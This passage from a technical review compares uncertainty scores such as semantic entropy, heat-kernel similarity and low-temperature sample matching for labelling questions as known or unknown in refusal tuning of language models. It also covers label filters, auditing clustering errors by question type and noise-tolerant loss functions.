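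In tests on 60 combinations of model and dataset, it beat semantic entropy in significantly more cases than chance would explain. With Llama 2 70B Chat, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.13 higher than that of the counting form. With Falcon 40B, it was higher on four datasets and slightly lower on the fifth. These models are from 2023.

Results with brief answers are less favourable. Nguyen and colleagues ran the heat-kernel version on six models and the same five datasets, prompting the models to answer as briefly as possible. Its mean AUROC matched that of counting clusters for two models and was lower for the other four.

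Their own alternative is simpler. For each answer, it adds up exp(f/c) over all the answers, where f is the similarity to each of them and c is a constant, usually 1. It then takes the logarithm of each sum, averages the logarithms and reverses the sign. Answers that closely resemble many others lower the score. This method beat the counting form on all six models, by 0.01 to 0.04. Its scale differs from that of entropy. With ten answers and c = 1, the score runs from −3.30 when all are identical to −2.46 when no two have anything in common, so all nine thresholds that Tjandra and colleagues tried would label every question known.

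This method measured similarity by the words two answers share in the same order, so "1,000" and "one thousand" have a similarity of zero. It therefore brings back the errors caused by differences in wording, which clustering by meaning was supposed to remove. Nguyen and colleagues also graded the answers by word overlap with the reference answers, so part of the gain may come from the kind of shared bias that Santilli and colleagues describe.

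Graded scores and better comparisons partly fix the same problem. In tests by Hoche and colleagues, the heat kernel's lead over semantic entropy fell from 0.067 to 0.030 when both used the trained encoder instead of the NLI model. Other methods keep some of the structure of clustering. Evidential Semantic Entropy nests partial answers inside fuller ones, and *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) divides each answer among several clusters so that answers near a boundary don't make the model look too certain.

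Chejarla's results suggest an even simpler score, the number of samples that match the low-temperature answer. It predicted that answer's errors with an AUROC of 0.836 using nine samples, compared with 0.824 for semantic entropy using ten. It suits refusal tuning because the low-temperature answer is also the training target. If that answer is "1 October 1998" and the samples are six copies of it, three of "1998" and one of "5 October 1998", the date rule counts nine matches whatever order the samples are in. Mistakes in comparing the other answers with one another don't affect the count. But every comparison uses the low-temperature answer, so if the clusterer can't handle its wording, all ten may fail.

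### Dropping doubtful questions

A developer can also keep the clusterer unchanged and discard the labels it is most likely to get wrong. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the developer drops every question with an entropy between 0.3 and 0.7. The remaining known questions have all ten answers in one cluster, and the remaining unknown ones have an entropy of at least 0.80, as with clusters of seven, two and one. If the clusterer wrongly splits a unanimous set in two, the developer now drops the question instead of training on a flipped label. The label flips only if the clusterer breaks the set into three or more parts, with at least three answers outside the largest.

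The refusal-tuning results of An and colleagues support training on clear cases in general, but they chose those cases with a probe, not semantic entropy, so the results don't show that this band works. The filter also removes some types of question more than others. If the clusterer often splits dates, the filter will remove many of the date questions that the model can answer, and most of those left may be ones it can't answer.

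A second filter keeps only the questions on which two clusterers give the same label. Its value depends on whether they make different mistakes. If each flips 6% of the labels and their errors are independent, the filter drops about 11% of the questions and leaves 0.4% of the remaining labels wrong. If both make the same mistake on 4% of the questions and each makes a separate mistake on another 2%, it drops about 4% and leaves 4.2% wrong. An NLI model and an LLM judge that both separate years from full dates would be close to the second case. Applying both the strict and the relaxed rule to the same verdicts can find questions where they share this mistake, with little extra computation.

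A third option is to have a strong model review the labels. *AutoRefine* (2026) describes a test of this on automated judges of computer code. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random in a set of 185 code changes and had Claude Opus 4.8 set aside the suspect ones. The share of wrong labels fell from 24.9% to 20.4%. Dropping the same number of labels at random left the share unchanged. In a second set, where the code didn't reveal the failures, the share fell from 25.2% to 14.0%, but the model did no better than a rule that dropped every "fail" label.

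The reviewer kept most of the failed changes labelled "pass" (19 of 22 in the first set and 10 of 11 in the second), partly because its prompt favoured keeping good changes. In refusal tuning, the corresponding error is a plausible wrong answer labelled "known", which a reviewer could easily miss for the same reason. Unlike these random flips, real clustering errors follow patterns, which might make them easier or harder to find.

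These filters can't deal with an error that the model repeats in every sample unless they bring in outside knowledge. A second model can supply some. In Chejarla's TriviaQA data, a model from another family repeated a wrong answer 22% of the time, whereas a new sample from the same model did so 46% of the time. By a rough calculation from the average accuracy, about 11% of the answers that the other model confirms are wrong, compared with 19% of those that a new sample confirms and 31% of all answers. But the other model fails to confirm 17% of the right answers, so this filter discards right answers that only the first model gives.

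### Auditing by question type

Filters can be applied without knowing how many labels are wrong. To measure that number, a person can audit a sample of questions by sorting all ten answers to each one by meaning, computing the entropy from those groups, and comparing the resulting label with the one from the clusterer. The audit counts flipped labels directly, whether false splits or false merges caused them.

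The sample should cover each type of question separately. If a fifth of the questions ask for dates, a random sample of 50 includes only about ten of them, enough to detect only the most frequent errors. If 50 date questions show no flips, the true flip rate for dates is probably below 6%, while ten flips would give an estimate of 20%, give or take 11 points. With five types at 50 questions each, one person would need a few days to sort the 2,500 answers. Two people should sort the dates and lists, because careful annotators may disagree about precision there.

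Standard measures of agreement can show why labels flip. The Fowlkes–Mallows index, one of the measures McCabe and colleagues used, combines the share of joined pairs that belong together with the share of pairs belonging together that the clusterer joined. For an audit, the two shares are more useful separately, because false merges lower the first and false splits lower the second. A developer can then choose a repair that fits the error, such as a date parser for false splits among dates or a stricter cut-off for false merges among names.

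### Training that tolerates wrong labels

The last possibility is to leave the wrong labels in place and change the training. According to *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025), a loss function tolerates noise if the same model minimises it on the clean labels and on the noisy ones. A simple example shows how this can work. Let p be the probability that a model answers a question instead of refusing. The loss is 1 − p if the label is known and p if it is unknown. For a question whose correct label is known, a flip with probability η gives an average loss of

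(1 − η)(1 − p) + ηp = η + (1 − 2η)(1 − p)

As long as η is below one half, this is smallest at p = 1, just as with clean labels. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, the minimum moves to p = 1 − η, because the loss is −ln p when the label is "known" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "unknown". A few wrong labels on confident answers can therefore produce very large losses.

Such losses were developed for classifiers, whereas refusal tuning trains a model to write text, so a developer would first have to define p, for example as the probability that the output does not begin with a refusal. The condition on η is harder to meet. If the clusterer flips most of the "known" labels for one kind of question, η is above one half for those questions, and the loss is smallest when the model refuses them all. Correcting for known flip rates, as in the analysis by Natarajan and colleagues,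 has the same problem unless the developer measures the rates for each type of question, which again requires an audit.
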